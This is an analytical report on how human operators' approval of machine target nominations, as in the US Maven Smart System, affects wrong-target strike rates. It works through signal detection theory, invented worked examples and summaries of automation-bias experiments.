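# Measuring Wrong-Target Errors When Human Operators Confirm Machine Target Nominations

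## What a classifier's error rate leaves out

In some weapons, software called a classifier sorts the objects in an image or other sensor record into types and picks out the ones that look like targets. A human operator then approves or rejects each one before an attack. Developers test the classifier and report how often it errs. Estimating how often the weapon attacks the wrong object also requires measuring the operators' performance, because they stop some of the classifier's mistakes and let others through.

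Much of the public evidence concerns one American system. The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which shows such detections on a digital map together with other intelligence. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel use it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through exercises, describes it as decision support that highlights images for analysts and then passes strike requests up the chain of command for approval. The "operator" in this report may therefore be several people who share the job.

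### From sensor to attack

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts how soldiers of the corps practised the sequence at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers decided the suggestion was correct, and the system sent a message to a wheeled rocket launcher.

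Each step can fail in its own way. The picture may be hours old, or snow may cover the object. The classifier scores each object's likeness to a tank, and the software treats the object as a target if its score reaches the decision threshold. Some objects that are not tanks score high. Maven's early algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and a year later in Afghanistan the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). A real tank can also score too low to reach the operator, who then cannot correct the omission.

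The software proposes each object above the threshold to the operator as a target. This proposal is a machine nomination, and it is wrong if the object is not a lawful or intended target. A wrong nomination can still have an accurate label, as when the software correctly labels a truck that is carrying farm workers rather than fighters.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the October 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, the survivor, said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's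 account is right, the mistake was a person's decision to treat the vehicle as a target. A test of object recognition would still score the detection as a success, because there was a vehicle on the road.

The operator then judges the nomination from what the interface displays, perhaps a small image with a label and a position, and approves or rejects it before an attack. In this step, called operator confirmation, the operator can approve a wrong nomination or reject a correct one.

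Even a sound approval can lead to a wrong-target strike, because the scene can change before the weapon arrives. The Economist's review describes an analyst who noticed, just before a drone strike, that a shepherd was walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, while Maven took less than one second when the team ran it on the same video. Neither the classifier's error rate nor the operator's covers people who enter the scene late, bad coordinates or stray munitions, so an assessment has to count these separately. Errors can also start before the approval, with outdated data, which Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, gives as the likely cause of the 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

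Whether a wrong nomination leads to an attack depends a good deal on what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator must approve each target, an unanswered nomination lapses without an attack. If the operator can only veto, the weapon attacks unless somebody objects in time, so a wrong nomination the operator never reviews has the same result as one the operator approves. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview, Manson calls that wording vague and says it implies supervision rather than human decision-making. On her reading, a veto might satisfy it.

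### The basic rates and a running example

Two numbers describe the operator's part. The catch rate is the share of wrong nominations that operators reject. The wrongful rejection rate is the share of correct nominations that they reject. The first of these gives the basic identity:

wrong approvals = wrong nominations × (1 − catch rate)

Correct approvals likewise equal correct nominations × (1 − wrongful rejection rate). A catch rate means little without the wrongful rejection rate, because an operator who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but the weapon never attacks anything.

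The numbers in the following example are invented. An area holds 1,000 objects, of which 100 are military and 900 civilian. The classifier nominates 90% of the military objects and 5% of the civilian ones. Operators reject 80% of the wrong nominations and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Military objects | Civilian objects |
|---|---|---|
| In the area | 100 | 900 |
| Nominations by the classifier | 90 | 45 |
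| Rejections by operators | 9 | 36 |
| Approvals | 81 | 9 |

The classifier nominates 45 of the 900 civilian objects, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The system-level misidentification rate, which counts only the civilian objects that the classifier nominates and operators then approve, is 1% per civilian object seen (9 of 900) and 10% per approved target (9 of 90). Someone who lives in the area would care about the 1%, the chance that operators approve an attack on any given civilian object. A commander about to order a strike needs the 10%, the chance that an approved target is a civilian object.

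A developer could also advertise this classifier as 94.5% accurate, because it sorts 945 of the 1,000 objects correctly. Yet 45 of its 135 nominations, a third, are wrong. This share is the prevalence of wrong nominations among those the operator has to judge. It is much larger than 5% because civilian objects outnumber military ones nine to one, so wrongly nominating 5% of them produces 45 wrong nominations alongside only 90 correct ones. The operators reduce the wrong share from a third to a tenth, but they lose nine correct targets in doing so, on top of the ten that the classifier never nominated.

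Now suppose the same operators can only veto nominations within a time limit, and they review half of them before it expires. They still reject 80% of the wrong nominations they review, but that is only 40% of all wrong nominations. The weapon therefore attacks 27 civilian objects instead of 9, and nearly a quarter of its attacks are on the wrong object. The classifier is the same in both cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

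### The reported Maven figures

Public figures for real systems mostly measure only the classifier. The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, relayed by Nordot, which said that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and 30% in snow. These figures are now old. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing, and mentions soldiers who noticed the algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. The 2026 software may do much better than the figures suggest, or worse in a place for which it has little training data.

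The figures also leave the denominator open. "Correctly identifies a tank 60% of the time" could mean that the software finds 60% of the real tanks, or that 60% of the objects it labels as tanks are tanks. In the running example the choice makes a difference:

- If the classifier finds only 60 of the 100 military objects and still nominates 45 civilian ones, operators approve 54 correct targets and 9 wrong ones, so 14% of approved targets are wrong. At 30% the figure is 25%.
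- If 60 of every 100 nominations are correct, operators approve 54 correct targets and 8 wrong ones, and 13% of approved targets are wrong. At 30% the figure is 34%.

The two readings nearly agree in good weather but diverge in snow. Both calculations assume that operators still catch 80% of the wrong nominations in bad conditions, which is doubtful because they see the same snowy image as the classifier.

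The soldiers scored 84% when identifying tanks for themselves, but a confirming operator starts from a label the machine has supplied, so the 84% should not stand in for the missing catch rate. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that people may favour a system's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Automation bias is this tendency to follow a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. Experiments on it give a better idea of the catch rate than tests of unaided skill do.

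Other reports on Maven's accuracy differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80% for identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. The places differed, and the measures may have too. Different measures can give very different figures for the same software. The classifier in the running example sorts 94.5% of objects correctly, but a third of its nominations are wrong.

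Figures published since 2024 do not repeat the tank comparison. The Economist's review reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It adds that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, the software still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. This rate uses yet another denominator, area, and implies 1,000 false detections in a search of 100 square kilometres. The review does not report how many false detections became nominations, or how many of those nominations an operator stopped. Manson told The Wire China that before the book there were no public examples of what an operator does with an algorithm.

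### The dispute over human approval

Militaries present human approval as the safeguard that makes an imperfect classifier acceptable. According to Probasco, the Maven Smart System lets operators decide faster while following the Army's accepted doctrine and decision workflow, and army leaders want to speed up decisions to dismiss targets as well as decisions to choose them. Supporters add that the machine also corrects human mistakes. Kraus describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A Maven team member who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011 told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot".

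Critics reply that speed and volume can make human approval meaningless. On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to secure human control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None came from the Defense Department, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how operators work.

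Some of that fear comes from the military's own ambitions. Army leaders hope for a thousand high-quality targeting decisions in an hour, Probasco writes, and the 18th Airborne Corps has run a targeting cell with roughly 20 people. If 20 people made a thousand decisions in an hour and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Kraus quotes an officer who described to Manson what agreeing with the algorithm was like: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus also quotes General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during its early support for Ukraine and expects that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

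The number of strikes alone proves less than critics sometimes suggest. Manson notes in the interview with Bateman that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but some of those targets may have come from lists drawn up well beforehand, and many teams can work in parallel. One cannot calculate the time per decision from a daily total without knowing how many people reviewed each target and for how long. The casualty record is also inconclusive. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, but also notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026) that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified, which makes it hard to tie a rise or fall in deaths there to the software.

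In the running example's terms, the two camps disagree about the catch rate. Operators who catch 80% of the wrong nominations still approve 9, but if they approve whatever appears, all 45 go through. Reporting on the war in Gaza describes something close to the second case. Keating cites the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas members, despite evidence that it erred as much as 10% of the time. If that figure means one nomination in ten was wrong, and operators caught none of the errors, then one approved target in ten was also wrong. The share of wrong targets among those approved is the same 10% for the invented weapon, even though a third of its nominations are wrong, because its operators stop four out of five wrong ones.

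## Combining classifier and operator error

The 9 wrong approvals in the running example result from one classifier setting and one group of operators. If developers make the classifier stricter, or operators become more willing to approve, every number in the table changes. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate these changes. It describes how a person or machine tells one kind of object from another when the evidence is ambiguous.

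### Evidence, sensitivity and the decision threshold

The scores that a detector gives to military and civilian objects form two overlapping bell curves. Military objects score higher on average, but a tank under netting may score lower than a large tractor, so no decision threshold separates the two groups completely. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) make the same point about radiologists, who sometimes report a cancer that is absent or miss one that is present because the evidence is usually ambiguous.

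Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate, the share of real targets that score above it, but also the false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the detector is guessing. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. Both rates together are enough to calculate it:

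d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645. The classifier in the running example has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its d′ is 1.282 + 1.645, or 2.93. Operators approve 90% of the correct nominations and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives them a d′ of 1.282 + 0.842, or 2.12.

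### Two detectors in series

An attack in the running example needs a yes from both the classifier and the operator. If the two make their errors independently, their rates multiply:

- joint hit rate = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81
- joint false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

These are the 81 correct and 9 wrong approvals described earlier. A single detector with the same two rates would have a d′ of 0.878 + 2.326, or 3.20.

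The operators have therefore raised d′ only from 2.93 to 3.20, although they cut the wrong targets from 45 to 9. Much of that cut comes from applying a stricter threshold. If developers had raised the classifier's threshold until it nominated 81 military objects instead of 90, it would have nominated 18 civilian ones with no human involved. The operators' own information accounts for the drop from 18 to 9. Compared with the stricter classifier, they halve the number of wrong targets, whereas a simple before-and-after count gives a fivefold reduction.

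Multiplying the rates is always correct if the 20% comes from counting what operators did with this classifier's wrong nominations. If it comes from a separate test with other pictures, multiplying assumes that operator errors are independent of classifier errors, and they may not be, since an object that confuses the classifier may well confuse a person too.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, worked out an early version of this analysis for flight decks, factories and power-plant control rooms, where a person checks alerts from an automatic monitor. They allowed the monitor's errors and the person's errors to be partly correlated. Designers usually choose the alert threshold that gives the monitor the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods's main result was that this threshold does not give the best performance for the monitor and the person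 together. They found that designers could gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when choosing the threshold.

In the running example, if developers lower the classifier's threshold until it finds 95 of the 100 military objects, its false-alarm rate rises to 10%, and operators receive 185 nominations instead of 135. At their old catch rate, they would approve 18 civilian objects instead of 9, and four or five more military ones. If the extra work also lowers their catch rate to 70%, they would approve 27 civilian objects.

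### What a yes/no nomination costs

A better way to combine two sources of evidence is to add up what each of them has, giving more weight to the more sensitive one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for this ideal pooling of independent evidence:

d′ = √(2.93² + 2.12²) = 3.62

With a d′ of 3.62, the weapon could attack the same 81 military objects and only about 3 civilian ones, instead of 9.

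The series arrangement falls short because the operator sees only the nomination, not the classifier's score. In the running example, an object that scores exactly at the threshold has a 16% chance of being military, while an object with the average score of a military vehicle has an 89% chance. Both are nominated, and the operator can infer only the average chance for all nominated objects, which is 67%. An operator with slight doubts about each of these two objects should reject the first and approve the second, but cannot tell them apart.

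The operator's inability to see rejected objects lowers d′ much less. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a 2025 experiment, gives exact formulas for a person who optimally uses a yes/no aid and may overrule it in both directions. With the running example's rates, and both kinds of mistake weighted equally, they give a d′ of 3.24, barely above the 3.20 of an operator who can only approve or reject nominations. Meyer and Kuchar also provide an approximation for the case where designers set the machine's threshold optimally, which gives about 3.35. The rest of the gap to 3.62 comes from reducing a score to yes or no.

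Meyer and Kuchar conclude more broadly that a second detector often adds little. They calculate that if a person and an aid each have a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person has a d′ of 1, together they can reach at most about 2.06, and a person who gives the aid slightly too little weight will lower their joint performance below what the aid achieves alone. An operator therefore helps most when the operator and the classifier are roughly equally sensitive.

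### How a nomination moves the operator's threshold

So far the operator's threshold has been fixed. In practice, a person who knows that the machine has flagged an object will usually accept weaker evidence than a person who looks at the same object without knowing this. Robinson and Sorkin described this in 1985 as a contingent criterion, a threshold that depends on what the machine has just reported.

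Lowering the threshold is reasonable up to a point. In the running example, military objects are 18 times as likely as civilian ones to be nominated (90% against 5%), so a nomination is itself evidence that an object is military. Given this evidence, operators with a d′ of 2.12 are most accurate if they lower the threshold by 1.36 standard deviations.

Suppose the 80% catch rate came from a test in which operators judged unlabelled pictures. The table shows what happens if the same people, with the same d′, move their threshold once they know the classifier has nominated the object.

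| Change in threshold (standard deviations) | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 91% | 22% | 70 | 4 | 5% |
| None | 80% | 10% | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 63% | 4% | 87 | 16 | 16% |
| −1.0 | 44% | 1% | 89 | 25 | 22% |
| −1.36 | 30% | under 1% | 90 | 31 | 26% |

The operators distinguish correct from wrong nominations equally well in every row. From the first row to the fourth, the equivalent d′ of classifier and operator together stays between 3.1 and 3.2, while wrong approvals rise from 4 to 25. Reporting only sensitivity (d′) would hide this increase, so an assessor needs the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate separately.

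Where the threshold ought to be depends on what each mistake costs. In signal detection theory the best threshold is the point where the evidence favours "target" by a ratio β:

β = (probability of a non-target ÷ probability of a target) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

One nomination in three is wrong in the running example, so the first factor is 0.5. The invented operators, who catch 80% of wrong nominations and reject 10% of correct ones, behave as if approving an attack on a civilian object were only about 1.25 times as bad as letting a military one go. If commanders consider it ten times as bad, the best approval threshold is much higher. Operators would then catch 97% of the wrong nominations and reject 38% of the correct ones, leaving 56 correct approvals and one or two wrong ones. This change requires no extra training in recognising vehicles, because it comes entirely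 from how the operators weigh the two mistakes, which military instructions can influence. The first factor also makes a lower threshold look reasonable for rarer kinds of wrong nomination.

### How far people fall short of ideal pooling

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) is the most detailed comparison of real people with these models. In three experiments, 113 adults at an Australian university judged whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange. The majority colour made up only about 52% of the dots. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid whose d′ was 3, and was told that the aid was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence.

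The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, but they could have gained far more from it. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven strategies that a person might use.

| Strategy | How far participants' d′ fell below it |
|---|---|
| Ideal pooling of both sources | 1.00 |
| Pooling with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Best contingent thresholds | 0.69 |
| Separate judgments, with one answer allowed only if both agree on it | 0.46 |
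| Leaving every decision to the better of the two | 0.29 |
| Following the aid at random on 93% of images | 0.11 |
| Tossing a coin whenever the two disagree | −0.27 (participants did better) |

The fourth row is the mirror image of the series arrangement. People who saw the aid's answer and used it as they liked did worse than they would have by judging separately and combining the two answers with a fixed rule. They also did worse than if they had copied the aid. The strength numbers made no measurable difference, which suggests that putting the classifier's score on the screen may not recover the lost information.

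These results look like the opposite of automation bias, because participants gave the aid too little weight. They moved their thresholds in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as they should have. Whether this is a failing depends on the goal. Without the aid, participants correctly rejected "orange" for 86% of the blue images. Their fitted thresholds imply that when the aid wrongly answered "orange", they still rejected it about 70% of the time. With the thresholds that maximise overall accuracy, they would have caught fewer than half of these errors. Bartlett and McCarley scored both kinds of mistake equally, which is acceptable in a dot-sorting experiment. For a weapon, an operator who trusts the machine less than its accuracy warrants may be preferable, provided that the operator's own judgment is good enough to find the errors.

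The data were less clear about how people arrive at their answers. A model in which participants shifted their thresholds too little fitted about as well as one in which they sometimes gave up their own judgment and deferred to the aid. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the threshold model, because the deference model requires people to differ greatly in how often they defer. The models differ in what they predict for obvious errors. An operator with a lowered threshold will still reject a school bus, but one who defers on 30% of nominations will also approve 30% of the nominated school buses. In the running example, an operator who defers this often would have a catch rate of 56% and a wrongful rejection rate of 7%, and the measured d′ would be 1.63 instead of 2.12. A drop in measured d′ when the machine's label appears is therefore a sign that operators have stopped looking at some of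 the objects.

Later experiments found the same inefficiency elsewhere. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the aid's accuracy. People made nearly the best possible use of an aid that was right 60% of the time, mainly because it provided little useful information, but they made poor use of aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, reports that people fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when their own task was hardest. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people comparing faces performed closest to the least efficient strategies on the list. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of humans combined their judgments much more efficiently than a human and a machine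 did.

None of these participants was a soldier deciding on an attack, and none had a commander waiting for an answer. In the 2017 experiments, they also learned after every image whether they had been right. Operators who confirm targets rarely get such feedback.

### Douer and Meyer's measure of human contribution

Another line of work asks how much of the final decision comes from the human at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, borrow a measure from information theory. Entropy, written H, is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. If Y is the machine's classification of an object and Z is whether the weapon attacks it, then

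human share = H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)

The share is 0 if the machine's answer is enough to predict every attack, and 1 if it does not help to predict them. Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an imagined autonomous weapon whose operator makes the best possible use of the machine's advice. Unlike the operators in the running example, this operator may also attack objects that the machine rejected. The human share falls below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than twice the human's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times the human's. They conclude that someone who has almost no effect on what the weapon does can satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop.

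In the running example, the operators' share is 28%. This measures how much influence they have, not how useful they are. If they tossed a coin for each nomination, they would catch only half of the wrong ones and reject half of the correct ones, yet their share would rise to 38%. A high share therefore does not show that human approval makes attacks more accurate, although a low share can show that it makes little difference.

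Douer and Meyer's model ignores time, so it also gives the same share to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who can only veto it. With a deadline, the two can differ greatly. In the running example, the time limit on vetoes tripled the number of civilian objects attacked.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, then tested the predictions on students in Tel Aviv. Sixty of them played quality inspectors who picked out defective items by the length of a rectangle on the screen. A red or green light showed the machine's advice. The researchers set the participants' d′ at 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Every participant worked with both a weak and a strong system, and afterwards rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

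| Participants' d′ | System's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Participants' rating of their own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model did well except in the second row, where poor judges worked with a good system. These judges interfered almost four times as much as they should have, and the joint d′ was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. In all four conditions, the joint d′ was 10–15% below the best possible value. Participants' ratings followed their measured share quite closely, although their opinion of the system influenced the ratings more than their actual contribution did.

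A second experiment, with 30 students whose d′ was 1, compared two systems of equal sensitivity but different thresholds. One system's threshold was so low that it flagged 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the good ones. The measured human share was 85% with this system and 43% with the other. A classifier tuned to miss almost nothing leaves most of the sorting to the operator, regardless of the operator's skill.

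### Which assumptions matter for targeting

The running example's rate of 1% per civilian object comes from counting approvals, so it holds however the evidence is distributed. The assumption of normal distributions matters when the assessor uses d′ to predict results at an untested threshold.

For that purpose, normal distributions are a fairly safe assumption, but equal variance is not. Swets's *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (1986) plotted hit rates against false-alarm rates at different thresholds, using data from psychology experiments and several practical fields. On axes scaled for normal distributions, the points lay close to a straight line, as expected if the curves are normal. But the slopes varied, and a slope other than 1 means that one curve is wider than the other. Unequal widths are likely in targeting, because "civilian object" covers everything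 from tractors to market stalls, while military vehicles come in a limited number of types. If the civilian scores are spread 1.5 times as widely as the military ones, and developers raise the classifier's threshold by half a standard deviation of the military scores, wrong nominations would fall from 45 to 22, not to 14 as the equal-variance model predicts.

An unstable threshold causes a different error. If an operator spends half a shift at the original threshold and half at one a standard deviation lower, the average catch rate is 62% and the d′ calculated from the pooled results is 1.89, although the operator's actual d′ was 2.12 throughout. An assessor might then order more recognition training for someone whose eyesight and knowledge are fine. More seriously, a catch rate from a short, calm trial describes only the threshold that operators used that day. For a weapon, this limitation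 matters more than the exact shape of the curves, because in the earlier table a shift of one standard deviation nearly triples the number of wrong approvals.

Treating the operator's decision as a yes/no answer is also a simplification. A real operator may be able to ask for another drone pass before deciding, which adds evidence and should raise d′. The laboratory numbers also may not transfer. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, examined an often-cited rule that an aid must be about 70% reliable before it helps. For soldiers identifying vehicles, the required reliability changed with the distance, the type of error the aid made, and whether the soldier had to find a vehicle or name its type. An assessor should therefore measure d′ separately for each of these tasks.

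The most consequential assumption is that every object is plainly either a target or not. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the standard theory uses two categories that never overlap, and they propose a version that allows degrees. The law still requires a yes or no before an attack, but whether a truck is a lawful target can depend on who is in it and what they are doing, which the image may not show. A d′ of 2.93 for telling military vehicles from civilian ones does not carry over to that judgment. If a truck of farm workers looks exactly like a truck of fighters, anyone who has only the image has a d′ of zero for telling them apart, and changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

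## When classifier and operator make the same mistakes

Assessors who measure the classifier's false-alarm rate of 5% and the operators' 20% in separate tests can multiply the two only if the errors are independent given the true identity of the object. For civilian objects, the condition is:

P(both call it a target | civilian) = P(classifier does | civilian) × P(operator does | civilian)

In words, if the classifier has mistaken a tractor for a tank, the operator must be no more likely to make that mistake than to mistake any other civilian object for a military one.

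The words "given the true identity" matter because the classifier and the operators will often agree even if their errors are independent. Operators who judged all 1,000 objects without help would call 270 of them targets, and the classifier nominates 135. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would overlap on about 36 objects. They overlap on 90, mostly because both recognise real military vehicles. That agreement is harmless, but civilians are harmed when both call more than 9 of the 900 civilian objects targets.

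### Why errors coincide

Some objects are ambiguous to anyone. Suppose 90 of the 900 civilian objects look much like military vehicles. The classifier nominates 27 of these and 18 of the other 810, so the total is still 45. Operators mistake 65% of the look-alikes and 15% of the rest for targets, so their average error rate is still 20%. Within each group, the classifier's errors and the operators' errors are independent. Operators now approve about 20 of the 45 nominated objects instead of 9, and about 18 of those 20 are look-alikes. Neither separately measured error rate has changed, but the catch rate has dropped from 80% to 55% because the classifier mainly nominates objects that operators also find difficult.

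Using the same sensor image has a similar effect, even with ordinary objects. If a shadow makes a water tank on a truck look like a gun turret, the classifier and the operator both mistake it for one. They might not make that mistake with an image of the same truck taken an hour later or from another angle. Having the operator check a different image is therefore more useful than having them review the one the classifier used.

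Shared background data can be worse, because the object itself may look clear. Suppose an outdated database entry lists a building as a barracks, the software nominates the building for that reason, and the operator checks the nomination against the same database. The operator cannot find the error. If 9 of the 45 wrong nominations in the running example came from outdated entries, and operators still caught 80% of the other 36, they would approve about 16 civilian objects. A trial that used only up-to-date entries would not detect this problem and would measure a catch rate of 80%.

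### The running example with correlated evidence

Signal detection theory can express this as a correlation between the classifier's evidence and the operator's. Let X be how strongly a civilian object resembles a target to the classifier, and Y how strongly it resembles one to the operator, both measured in standard deviations from the civilian average. The classifier nominates the object if X is above 1.645, which is true of 5% of civilian objects. An unaided operator calls it a target if Y is above 0.842, which is true of 20%. Suppose the correlation between X and Y is 0.5. This value is an assumption, since no public study reports the correlation for a targeting system.

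For an object with a given score x, the operator's evidence is then normally distributed with a mean of 0.5x and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.866. The chance that the operator also takes the object for a target is

Φ((0.5x − 0.842) ÷ 0.866)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a share, the reverse of z. For a civilian object that only just reaches the classifier's threshold the chance is 49%, and for one with a score of 2.5 it is 68%. Averaging over all civilian objects above the threshold gives the joint rate:

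P(X > 1.645 and Y > 0.842) = ∫ φ(x) Φ((0.5x − 0.842) ÷ 0.866) dx = 0.029, with x running from 1.645 upwards

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. Since 2.9% of the 900 civilian objects is 26, operators approve 26 of the 45 wrong nominations and catch only 19, or 42%.

The fall is so steep because the classifier has already selected unusual objects. Wrongly nominated objects score 2.06 on average with the classifier, so their expected score with the operator is 1.03, which is above the operator's threshold of 0.842.

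The same calculation for military objects gives a joint hit rate of 83.2%, slightly more than the 81% expected if the classifier's and operator's judgements were independent, because they also tend to recognise the same tanks. About 24% of approved targets are now wrong.

| Correlation of the evidence | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of approved targets |
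|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 9% | 82 | 17 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 8% | 83 | 26 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 5% | 85 | 38 | 31% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 90 | 45 | 33% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the operators no longer improve on a stricter classifier. If developers raised the classifier's threshold until it nominated the same 83 military objects, it would nominate 22 civilian ones without any human involved, fewer than the 26 that get past the operators. Ideal pooling would not rescue much either. For correlated evidence its formula becomes

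d′ = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

where d₁ and d₂ are the two sensitivities and ρ is the correlation. With the running example's values of 2.93 and 2.12, the result drops from 3.62 under independence to 3.02, barely above the classifier's own 2.93. At a correlation of 0.73, the operators' evidence adds nothing at all to the classifier's.

### Counting the same evidence twice

These figures assume that operators keep the threshold they use when working alone. But an operator who sees the machine's conclusion will usually add it to their own impression, and may not realise how much of it reflects information they already had. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) models this mistake.

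In this model, evidence is a set of cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Awareness of the overlap runs from 0, for someone who treats all the AI's evidence as new, to 1, for someone who discounts the repeated part correctly. Trust, β, multiplies the weight the person gives the AI, so 1 means no discount and 0.5 means half the weight. A person with zero awareness adds their own evidence to β times the AI's.

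An invented case shows why a stronger AI can then do more harm. An operator judges vehicles by ten equally useful cues and is right 76% of the time. An AI that reads one of the same ten cues is right 59% of the time on its own. If the operator fully trusts it and treats its answer as new evidence, that cue counts twice, and the operator's accuracy falls to 75.2%. A better AI reads three of the ten cues and is right 65% of the time. Now three cues count twice, even when they mislead, and the operator's accuracy falls to 74.8%. Accuracy recovers as the AI reads more of the cues, returning to 76% when it reads all ten, because every cue then counts twice and the cues are again weighted equally. The loss never exceeds 1.3 percentage points here, though an operator who trusts the AI too much would lose more.

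If the AI also has some cues of its own, there is a range in which the team does better than either member. Kong and colleagues derive its limits for a person with zero awareness. They measure capability as τ, which equals d′² ÷ 2. The team beats the person alone once the AI's capability exceeds

τ_aug = τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β

and the AI alone beats the team once its capability exceeds

τ_auto = τ_H × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) ÷ (4βλ)

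where τ_H is the person's capability. If the first formula gives zero or less, even a weak AI helps. With full trust (β = 1), the limits are as follows, with the AI's capability as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | up to 2.37 | above 2.37 |
| 50% | never | up to 1.62 | above 1.62 |
| 70% | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.27 | above 1.27 |
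| 90% | below 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.07 | above 1.07 |

Less trust shrinks the region where the AI does harm, because the person gives less weight to the repeated cues. But it also means a strong AI on its own outperforms the team sooner. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI and the overlap. Telling operators to trust the machine exactly as much as its accuracy warrants can be bad advice if they double-count. A person with full awareness and full trust never does worse than either source alone.

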